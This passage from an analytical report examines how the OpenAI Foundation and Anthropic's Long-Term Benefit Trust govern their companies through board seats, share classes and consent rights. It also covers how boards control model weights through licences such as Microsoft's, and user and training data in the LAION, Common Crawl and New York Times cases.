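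Not For Private Gain quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, as testifying at the Musk trial that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, so this was not a full account of its powers. But he assigned safety to the company the Foundation is supposed to oversee, which suggests that its governing role may not be foremost in its directors' minds.

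One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on the company's board see its plans and accounts and can question its executives. A Foundation board composed only of outsiders could be as poorly informed as the earlier OpenAI board that learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Kolter's role is a compromise between independence and access. He has no seat on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

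Jill Horwitz, who co-wrote Aprill and colleagues' study of charities' subsidiaries, has a more basic objection, which is that appointing directors is not the same as controlling what they do. Her point would apply even if nobody sat on both boards. A wholly independent Foundation could choose excellent directors who then approved a deal it opposed. Unless the deal required the Foundation's consent or fell within the Safety and Security Committee's powers, the Foundation could only argue with the directors or replace them.

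### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's trustees are a separate body from its directors, so it avoids the problem of overlapping boards. But it divides the choice of directors between the trust and the company's seven co-founders. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, describes five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
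| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders, with a single share | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | The remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
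| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, so they can fill those three seats without anyone else's support. One of the trust's seats requires an additional approval. If anyone outside the trust controls that approval, the trust can fill only three seats on its own.

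Under the charter in force before the listing, investors had a seat of their own. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust could elect four directors. Under the new rules, the founders have a majority in the vote that fills all three seats outside the trust's control.

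The same pseudonymous post shows how a vacancy can undo a formal majority. In early October 2026 the trust had only three directors on the board, because it had not replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. The board could therefore split three to three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have had the deciding vote. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but it left the seat empty for about five months.

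Through the founders' share, founders can keep voting power after giving up most of their financial interest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in how the group votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split the same way as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

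After that, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, according to Reuters in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Staggering the board this way slows a hostile takeover, since a bidder can normally contest only about a third of the seats each year. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's relative influence should grow as the founders leave.

The trust had four trustees in October 2026, with a fifth seat vacant. They were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, but must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Because the trust controls the board,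 Anthropic has an exemption from Nasdaq's usual independence rules, which it used to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

Notice gives the committee a chance to object, but not a veto. The trustees are more independent of management than the directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, but they have less direct authority. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the trust and its trustees have no power over day-to-day management or strategy. Besides choosing directors, they can only give advice.

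### Who can overrule the trust

From the beginning, Anthropic allowed its stockholders to overrule the trustees. Lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that a supermajority of stockholders could change it, as a safeguard against the trustees' actions. The required majority would rise as the company gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful.

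Critics noticed that the safeguard could defeat the purpose of the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed to Anthropic's statement that stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It also quoted the trust's designers, who explained that the company, and large enough groups of long-standing stockholders, could enforce the trust agreement. If investors could easily assemble the necessary majority, the trustees would have to avoid offending them.

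Earlier reports put that majority at 85 percent of the voting power. The charter in force just before the listing contained no such rule, and loops found no provision that would let other stockholders override the trust. One clause allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. Any power to act without the trustees therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when the post appeared on 7 October. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have restricted how the trust chose directors.

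The listing changed who could form a majority. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) lists the prospectus's main points and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' part in this may come from Class E stock. A month before the prospectus appeared, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues.

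Mowshowitz's summary identifies the groups but gives no percentage, so the majority required since the listing is uncertain. If the old figure of 85 percent applied to the general vote, the founders would start with 50.1 percent and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes, to overrule the trust. Everyone else together has only 49.9 percent, so no coalition of investors could reach even a simple majority without the founders.

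On that assumption, the founders' share protects the trust from outside investors but makes it more dependent on the founders. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, have no general vote. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have too few votes to overrule the trust. The people who run the company, along with employees who work for them, would be best placed to do so.

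Mowshowitz goes further and expects the founders largely to run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts. This is plausible because the founders include the chief executive and the president, who also chairs the board. But under the current rules, which the founders can change, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three if all four seats are filled and the four agree.

Anthropic bases its case for the design on the view that ordinary corporate incentives are a poor guide to decisions that affect the whole world. It wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted its directors to be properly accountable at "key junctures", when its choices could have consequences far beyond the company. Trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose directors without considering the share price. The designers called the trust a modest experiment, which is partly why they included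 a way to change it.

The argument for the founders' share, and so for letting them overrule the trust, rests on their judgment and commitment, because unlike the trustees they have a large financial stake. According to KSL, the prospectus describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which may be true. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion.

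Anthropic also says that it wants long-term flexibility in case circumstances change. If nobody could alter the trust, incompetent or hostile trustees might gain control of it and keep its power indefinitely. The company's public benefit purpose would still bind the directors, but the trustees would choose who interpreted it. Some way of overruling the trustees is therefore reasonable, though it would be a better safeguard if the executives whom the trust is meant to check could not use it themselves.

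### When a mission body objects to a licence

Suppose each company wants to license its best model to a business partner. The partner would receive a copy of the weights and could run the model on its own servers. Each company's executives support the deal, but its mission body believes the deal would give the partner too much power.

At OpenAI, the Foundation would first check whether the deal needed its consent. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires written approval for a "sale of material assets" and for a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that normally covers a merger or the sale of most of a company. It does not mention licences. The Foundation might be able to claim a veto over an exclusive and permanent licence because it is close to a sale, but probably not over an ordinary licence that let OpenAI keep using the model.

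The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, could step in if the objection concerned safety or security. But OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security decision, as Not For Private Gain pointed out. An objection to the partner's growing economic or political power might not qualify. In that case, the Foundation would have to use its power over directors.

The Foundation's board could act almost as quickly as the board that dismissed Altman in 2023. It can remove a director of OpenAI Group by its own vote, without calling a shareholder meeting, and then appoint a replacement who opposes the deal. If its members already agreed, the change could take a few days.

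The overlap makes such agreement unlikely. Suppose that the nine directors with two seats vote the same way on both boards, and that Kolter and Christiano oppose the licence. The company's board will approve it if at least five of the nine are in favour. The Foundation needs six of its 11 votes to act, so at least four of the nine must join Kolter and Christiano. The Foundation would therefore act against a licence that the company's board had approved only if the nine split exactly five to four.

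In the five-to-four case, the Foundation would need to replace only one of the five. Other cases are possible if directors take their separate duties seriously, because a director could approve the licence as good for the company and then oppose it as bad for the mission. But that director would be voting to remove a colleague, or themselves, over a decision they had supported.

At Anthropic, the trust might hear about the deal before it went through. Under the charter in force before the listing, the company had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. A licence that handed over the weights would probably count as a transfer, while one that let the partner use the model on Anthropic's own servers might not. The notice gave the trustees time to speak to the directors they had elected, but it did not give the trust a veto.

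Those four directors could reject the licence by four votes to three if the board voted on it. They would not have to follow the trustees' advice, because they have their own legal duties. If some of them supported the deal, the trust could remove them and elect replacements. No other stockholder votes with the Class T share, so the trust would not need public investors' support. If the trustees decided by majority, as they do when appointing new trustees, three of the four serving in October 2026 would have to agree.

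This could also take only days if the trustees had candidates ready. Finding a suitable director could take much longer, judging by the seat that Kreps left. The founders could respond by asking employees to vote with them to overrule the trust. Such a vote would probably take weeks to organise, so the trust might block the licence first and lose its powers later.

The OpenAI Foundation has the stronger legal position if the objection is about safety, because its committee can stop a release without replacing anyone. Anthropic's trust is more likely to act on an objection about the partner's power, since none of its trustees would be reversing their own decision. Either body would need to act before its company signed the contract. New directors could refuse to approve another licence, but the company would still be bound by the first, and the partner might already have the weights.

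## Models: ownership, licences and copies

OpenAI's founders first planned to control their technology by owning it. In June 2015, six months before OpenAI began, Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk that a foundation own whatever the new laboratory made, and that five people decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. In November he suggested that the bylaws require the board's consent to release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts refer to that rule. techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises both emails, which became evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

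The company probably owns most of OpenAI's models today. Employers ordinarily own what their staff make, and most of the staff moved from the nonprofit to the company in 2019. The California Attorney General's memorandum refers to the intellectual property "of the NFP or the PBC as the case may be", so the Foundation may own some of it, but the memorandum does not specify what each owns. Even if the Foundation owned every model, it would have less control than Altman's emails imply, because the law protects models imperfectly and the company has already licensed them.

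### What the law protects

No registry records who owns a model. Developers rely mainly on trade secret law to protect their models. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights on a developer's guarded servers easily fit this definition. The developer can sue anyone who steals the weights or breaks a promise to keep them confidential, but not a competitor who discovers the same methods independently. The protection ends once the secret becomes generally known.

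Copyright would be stronger, because it binds even people who come across a copy innocently. It covers code that people write, but whether it covers weights is unsettled. American copyright law requires a human author, and an automated procedure calculates the individual numbers in a model. The counterargument is that engineers choose the model's design, data and training settings, so the weights express their choices much as a compiled program expresses its source code. If copyright does not apply and a thief posts the weights online, the developer can pursue the thief but may have no claim against people who download the file a year later. Patents are little help, because an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it.

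Much of the value is also in what employees know. California's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor. Courts in some other states will bar people from a new job if they could hardly do it without using a former employer's secrets, but California's courts refuse to. An engineer who leaves OpenAI may not take the weights or confidential documents, but may use general skill and experience. The boundary between secrets and experience is hard to draw when the most useful knowledge is which expensive experiments failed, and why.

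The owner of a model cannot stop the people who built it from building a similar one elsewhere. Former OpenAI employees did this after founding Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati have each since started an AI company.

### What a licence gives away

A licence lets someone else use an asset without transferring ownership. A board with a mission values ownership mainly for the power to refuse use of the model, and granting a licence means promising not to refuse the licensee. How much control the board gives up depends on how the licensee gets access. If a customer uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer can stop a harmful use by closing the account and deal with any contract dispute afterwards. A partner who lawfully holds a copy of the weights can use them without further permission until the licence ends. The developer could sue, but the court would consider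 whether the partner had broken the terms of the licence, and a model can be dangerous even when no terms have been broken.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act defines the "owner" of a trade secret to include anyone who rightfully holds a licence to it, so a licensed partner may be able to sue a thief in its own name.

A licence to future models gives away even more, because the owner commits itself before anyone knows what those models will be able to do, and a board elected years later is still bound by it. Under an exclusive licence, the owner also promises not to give the same rights to anyone else. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI has covered future models and has been exclusive.

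### Microsoft's licence before 2025

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The companies' contract defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically ...", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI said that it needed money for computing power and that building a product would have changed its focus. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". If so, OpenAI could at that stage refuse to license any particular model to Microsoft.

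In September 2020 OpenAI used that option for GPT-3, then its most powerful language model. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive. OpenAI (2020) did not use that word, and stressed that other customers would keep their access through its API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. The two accounts are consistent if only Microsoft received rights to the model itself and everyone else could only send it text and receive replies.

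By November 2023 Microsoft appears to have had a standing right to much more. On the day OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, told customers that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need to deliver on our innovation agenda". A few days later he claimed that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI. He had reasons to exaggerate both times, but both claims are also what one would expect from a licensee that no longer had to ask for permission.

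OpenAI's website stated that the nonprofit's board, which then had six members, would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI. It said an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", as VentureBeat quoted it. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

On paper, this was a remarkable power. OpenAI expected AGI to be the most valuable thing it would ever make. The board could take it out of Microsoft's licence by making a finding of fact, without having to dismiss an executive, buy anything back or prove that Microsoft had done wrong. The board could then have sold the system, shared it or left it unused.

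In practice the power had several weaknesses. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a December 2024 report by The Information that the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A board alarmed by a new model would have had to show that the model could generate that much profit. Siegler, a technology commentator, adds that the board was supposed to consult Microsoft first. Microsoft would also probably have been hosting the system on its own servers when it lost the right to use it.

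Accounts also differ on what Microsoft would have lost if AGI had been declared. OpenAI's website said the AGI system itself was excluded from Microsoft's rights. Willison says Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology in general, and Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* says it might have lost access to future models.

### How the AGI exception disappeared

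The exception went in two steps, six months apart.

| Period | Who would determine that AGI had arrived | What this would have ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until October 2025 | The nonprofit's board | Microsoft's rights to AGI, and on some accounts to other technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of revenue and its rights to research methods |
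| Since April 2026 | Nobody, under the terms announced | Nothing, under the terms announced |

Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. It also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The panel therefore received a much smaller power than the board had held, because its finding could change how long Microsoft's other privileges lasted but not Microsoft's rights to the models. The nonprofit lost its exclusive claim to AGI on the day the restructuring took effect, although the attorneys general had just secured its continuing control of the company.

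The announcement did not specify the panel's members or methods. Transformer noted that it was unclear how verification would work or what definition of AGI the experts would use.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI put models "intended for internal deployment or research only" in this category. Under the October terms, OpenAI's board could not have kept a dangerous model from Microsoft just by deciding not to release it, because Microsoft had rights to unreleased models too. The weights of other models were expressly outside the research category, so the longer term applied to them.

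OpenAI also agreed that Microsoft could pursue AGI independently. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute limits, which OpenAI described as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The Foundation appoints no directors at Microsoft, so it would have no say over what Microsoft built this way.

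On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their agreement had not changed, including Microsoft's exclusive licence, the definition of AGI and the process for determining it. They amended the agreement on 27 April. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

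Willison takes those last words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are very probably right about the payments. But the companies did not mention the expert panel or the rights to research methods, so a finding of AGI might still end those rights before 2030. Neither company mentioned a Foundation vote on the change.

### The case for a fixed licence and the case against

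The companies' stated reasons are commercial. Microsoft wrote that greater predictability would help them build and run AI systems together at scale, while leaving both free to pursue new opportunities. A licence that might end on a disputed finding about the nature of intelligence is hard to plan around, and harder to explain to investors before a stock market listing. The amendment also lets OpenAI give other firms rights comparable to Microsoft's without breaking its contract, as PPC Land explains. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had agreements with Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that the amendment gave it Microsoft's permission to offer all its services there.

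Ending exclusivity is a mixed gain for the Foundation. OpenAI Group has more freedom to choose its partners, but each partner that receives a copy of the weights is another organisation that the Foundation cannot instruct. Microsoft kept all of its own access, and eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* reports that Microsoft's chief executive intends to make full use of it.

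Not For Private Gain called the end of nonprofit governance of AGI "a poignant loss" in November 2025. The campaign argued that OpenAI had created its commercial subsidiary to finance the safe development of AGI for everyone, and had now turned that means into the end. While the exception lasted, OpenAI could have decided not to commercialise AGI if that was best for humanity. The campaign conceded that this power would be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

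Siegler objected to the old clause because he thought it was a "huge conflict of interest" for OpenAI's board to declare AGI. He preferred a panel of experts, although he doubted that they could agree on a definition. His concern was reasonable, because a declaration would have freed OpenAI from obligations to its largest investor. But his objection was about who should decide, and the companies could have met it by giving the decision to independent experts while keeping the protection that left AGI outside the licence.

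A better reason not to regret losing the clause is that it was a poor safety device. It depended on how capable or profitable a system was, but a system can become dangerous before it does most jobs better than people. It was also all or nothing, so the board could not have used it to withhold one risky model and license the next. The October terms instead mention safety guardrails, which could in principle apply to individual models. The companies have not published these guardrails, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Foundation could use them to make Microsoft stop running a model.

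### The six consent rights

Microsoft's licence was in place before OpenAI Group existed in its present form. For later deals, the Foundation's most direct protection is paragraph 7 of the California memorandum. As long as the Foundation holds its Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its prior written approval to:

1. amend the company's Corporate Governance Guidelines;
2. amend the article of its charter that states the mission;
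3. agree to or complete a Deemed Liquidation Event or "any sale of material assets" of the company and its subsidiaries, "taken as a whole";
4. issue more Class N stock;
5. issue or create most other kinds of stock that carry a vote on directors;
6. change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the rights of the Class N holder.

Only the third item concerns what the company owns. The others protect the mission's wording, the company's governance rules or the Foundation's voting rights. None of the six mentions models, weights or intellectual property.

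The third item is well drafted in some respects. The company must get approval before it signs a definitive agreement, so it cannot present the Foundation with a contract that is already binding. The item also covers assets that subsidiaries hold, so the company cannot avoid the rule by moving a model into a subsidiary that then sells it.

The words "taken as a whole" most naturally mean that an asset must be material to the entire group. Delaware's corporation statute sets a higher bar, requiring a stockholder vote only when a company disposes of "all or substantially all" of its assets. But the statute covers decisions to "sell, lease or exchange" those assets, while the memorandum mentions only a "sale".

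**Selling a model outright.** The Foundation could veto a deal in which OpenAI Group sold another company its best model, including the weights, the code and the right to stop others from using them. The deal would plainly be a sale, and the model would plainly be material because it brings in most of the company's revenue.

The sale of a smaller model is a harder case. In October 2025 OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent at $135 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. A specialised biology model that sold for $1 billion would be worth 0.2 percent of that. Materiality in a corporate document normally refers to financial importance, so the company could argue that the sale was immaterial even if the model could help someone design a pathogen.

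**Granting a broad, non-exclusive licence.** Suppose instead that a partner paid for a copy of the weights and the right to run, modify and sell the model until 2032, while OpenAI Group kept ownership and went on using it. This would not ordinarily be called a sale. American copyright law similarly includes exclusive licences in its definition of a transfer of ownership, but not non-exclusive ones. The Foundation could reply that a copy with such broad rights gives the partner nearly everything a buyer would want. That argument would be reasonable for a permanent licence that the company could never cancel, but weak for one with an end date.

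The other half of the third item, a Deemed Liquidation Event, might cover some exclusive licences. The memorandum does not define the term, but the definition in the National Venture Capital Association's template charter for start-ups includes an "exclusive license" of substantially all of a company's assets. If OpenAI Group's definition is similar, the Foundation could veto a very large exclusive deal. That veto would be of limited use because Microsoft has a licence through 2032, so OpenAI Group cannot offer anyone else fully exclusive rights to the same models before then. OpenAI Group can more easily grant non-exclusive licences, which the consent right is least likely to cover.

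**Publishing the weights.** If OpenAI Group put its best model online for anyone to download, it would lose more than in either of the other cases, because it could never again stop anyone from using that model. But the release would have no buyer and no price, so a court would have to read "sale" very broadly to cover it, and the Foundation probably has no veto under paragraph 7. To block the release, the Foundation would have to use its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release on safety grounds. Microsoft has also had some say. The October 2025 agreement allowed OpenAI to release the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria", which suggests that Microsoft's contract had previously restricted such releases.

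The memorandum's rules on notice leave a similar gap. Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction of its Class N rights or a move out of the state. The list does not include a sale of material assets, so paragraph 19 would not require notice before the Foundation agreed to sell a model if the deal did not change who controlled the company.

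### The Foundation's own access

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum provides for a Support and Services Agreement between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including advanced research, intellectual property, AI models and help from the company's employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the decision of the Foundation's board prevails. The agreement cannot end without the Foundation's written consent.

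These terms are generous compared with Microsoft's licence, which expires in 2032, because the Foundation's access is free and has no end date. The Foundation could use it to have OpenAI's best models work on medical research, or to have outside scientists examine a model whose safety it doubted. Because the Foundation can borrow the company's engineers and look inside its models, the second use would mean the board did not have to rely entirely on what executives choose to report.

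The right to use a model does not include the right to keep others from using it. Hart and Moore defined ownership as only the second right, and paragraph 13 does not give that right to the Foundation. The Foundation could use its access to examine a model and conclude that nobody should run it, but OpenAI Group and Microsoft could keep running their copies until the Foundation used some other power to stop them. This would be true even if the Foundation had a complete copy of the weights on its own machines.

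The Foundation probably could not insist on such a copy. Any arrangement for access to research and intellectual property must "preserve the value" of that property. The company could argue that an extra copy increases the risk of theft, and that the Foundation can do everything it reasonably needs on the company's servers. The Foundation's board has the final say on which resources it needs, but the memorandum does not expressly give it the final say on how to protect them. The requirement to preserve value would also make it hard for the Foundation to publish a model or pass it to a third party.

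That could matter if OpenAI ever had to honour the best-known promise in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. That assistance might well include models. The attorneys general required the company to adopt the Charter, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. The Foundation could study the models under paragraph 13 and decide that it was time to help, but it would need the company's directors to hand them over.

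Disputes under paragraph 13 may also be rare even when they are warranted, because the two boards overlap and most of the people who would settle a disagreement would sit on both.

### Open release

Openly releasing a model's weights is the only form of disposal that a board cannot reverse. A company that sells a model might buy it back, and a licence eventually expires. But once people have downloaded the weights, they can run, copy and alter the model on their own machines, and the developer usually does not know who they are.

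The Allen Institute for AI deliberately publishes the weights of its Olmo language models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants everyone a perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission. It is legally uncertain whether copyright covers weights, but this makes little difference here because the institute has permanently given any copyright permission that users would need. Trade secret law no longer protects the weights because they are public.

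In a nonprofit of this kind, the board controls a model almost entirely through the decision to publish it. Before release, the directors can order more tests, remove a capability, delay or refuse. After release, they can take the files off the institute's website and decline to publish a successor. If researchers discover a year later that the model is unusually good at writing malicious software, the institute can warn people but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

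The permanence also has an advantage, because a board that drifts from its mission, or a partner that gains influence over it, cannot make a published model private again. OpenAI's later directors were able to decide that its original commitment to open source no longer applied to its best models. The Allen Institute's future directors could decide the same about unreleased models, but Olmo would stay available to everyone who already has it.

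## Data: collections, user records and promises about them

Outsiders' rights and the promises made to them limit what a board may do with data, and how much it can decide depends on the kind of data. The three main kinds are training collections, records of users' conversations and files, and model outputs. Nonprofits have published some of the largest training collections, and customers can use a model's outputs to train a rival model.

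### Collections that nonprofits publish

European Union law lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, and the copyright owners cannot opt out. A similar exception covers companies unless the owner opts out. Critics object that a nonprofit can gather material under the research exception and publish it, and that companies then use it to train commercial models.

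The best-known example is LAION, a small research association in Germany. In 2022 it published LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images. Stability AI, a commercial developer, helped pay for the computing, and its image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on part of the collection. The photographer Robert Kneschke found some of his pictures in the dataset and asked LAION to remove them. LAION replied that it had only links, not images. When he sued, however, it did not dispute that it had made a copy, according to TechnoLlama's *LAION wins copyright infringement lawsuit in German court*.

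A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024. D Young & Co's *Robert Kneschke v LAION eV* noted that the court had read "scientific purposes" broadly, since the dataset could later train commercial systems. The appeal court upheld the ruling on 10 December 2025. Freshfields explains that it also held that the general exception applied, because the photographer's opt-out was not machine-readable. The ruling is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

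German law withholds the research exception from an organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* reports that the appeal court found the dataset's commercial users had no such influence over LAION. A nonprofit's board can therefore pass this test by staying independent of companies, even if those companies are the main users of the data the nonprofit publishes.

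The critics' argument has a weakness in LAION's case. LAION saved companies the work of finding and filtering billions of images, but because it published links, a company that wants to train on the images has to copy them itself and needs its own legal basis for doing so. Grünecker points out that the ruling covers only making datasets, not training on them.

Common Crawl, an American nonprofit, collects and publishes the contents of web pages. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others have trained models on its archive of billions of pages. In November 2025, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic alleged that Common Crawl had "opened a back door" to paywalled news articles and appeared to be lying to publishers about this (quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*). He also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each given Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023.

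Common Crawl replied that it does not lie to publishers or scrape paywalled material. The two sides may partly be describing the same facts differently. Many news sites send the whole article to a reader's browser and then run code that hides it from non-subscribers. A crawler that never runs this code receives the full text. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* treats this as getting around the paywall, while Common Crawl apparently does not.

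The two sides also disagree about removal, which is the better test of what a nonprofit controls after releasing data. Reisner found that many New York Times articles still seemed to be in the archive after the newspaper asked Common Crawl to remove them. Common Crawl answered that it had made the requested changes "to the extent technically possible" and had never claimed the work was instantaneous or complete, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

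Publishers have since made more specific demands. MediaPost reports that the News/Media Alliance, a trade group, wants Common Crawl to prohibit AI uses in its terms, put a warning on its opt-out list and remove articles on request. In June 2026 another group, Digital Content Next, demanded by letter that Common Crawl stop scraping and remove what it had already taken, according to the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026).

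After a dataset is released, somebody still has to host, document and maintain it. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that this work needs rules even though the information itself is not scarce. A board can make such rules for its own copy. In December 2023, for example, LAION took LAION-5B offline after Stanford researchers found that it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Eight months later LAION released a version without 2,236 suspect links, but anyone who had downloaded the original could still use it.

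Common Crawl's board could also stop collecting new pages, which would matter because a model trained only on old pages goes out of date. But the largest developers run their own crawlers, so universities and small companies would lose the most. A ban on AI use in Common Crawl's terms of use would have a similar effect, since careful researchers would probably obey it and determined companies might not.

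A board has much more control before release. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is openly licensed or in the public domain. Choosing such text greatly reduces the risk of claims from copyright owners. Another option is a data trust, in which trustees hold pooled data for the benefit of the people it came from. The trustees can refuse access to a user, or end it later if they have not handed over a copy. But they have to pay for secure servers, and outside researchers find the data harder to examine.

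### A court order to keep deleted chats

A company's managers can normally decide whether to keep or delete user records, because the records usually stay on servers the company uses. OpenAI had promised to erase its copy of a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. On 13 May 2025, a federal court in New York overrode that promise by ordering OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The order was made in a copyright infringement case that The New York Times and other news organisations had brought against OpenAI.

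The news organisations suspected that people who used ChatGPT to read articles without paying were more likely to delete those conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected that they had no evidence for this and could instead sample the tens of billions of conversations it already kept. It also argued that the order would require months of engineering work and force it to ignore its users' privacy choices. OpenAI was defending itself against the lawsuit as well as protecting its users, but the order did conflict with its promise.

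The order stayed in force for more than four months. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides agreed to, OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving conversations from accounts associated with a list of websites.

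The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules protected them adequately, according to the National Law Review. In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing tools that could search their content, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

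OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the operating company when the court issued the preservation order, but no board can authorise a company to disobey a court. This limit may be justified, because a company accused of breaking the law should not be free to destroy evidence, whatever its mission. A board that wants to protect users from such orders has to limit what the company records. OpenAI already offered some business customers a service that retained none of their data. However, a company may need records to investigate misuse of its models.

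### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Bankruptcy can take the final decision about user records away from a board. Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and offered its app, models and user data for sale. It is included only as a comparison, because it is an ordinary company with no nonprofit or trust above it.

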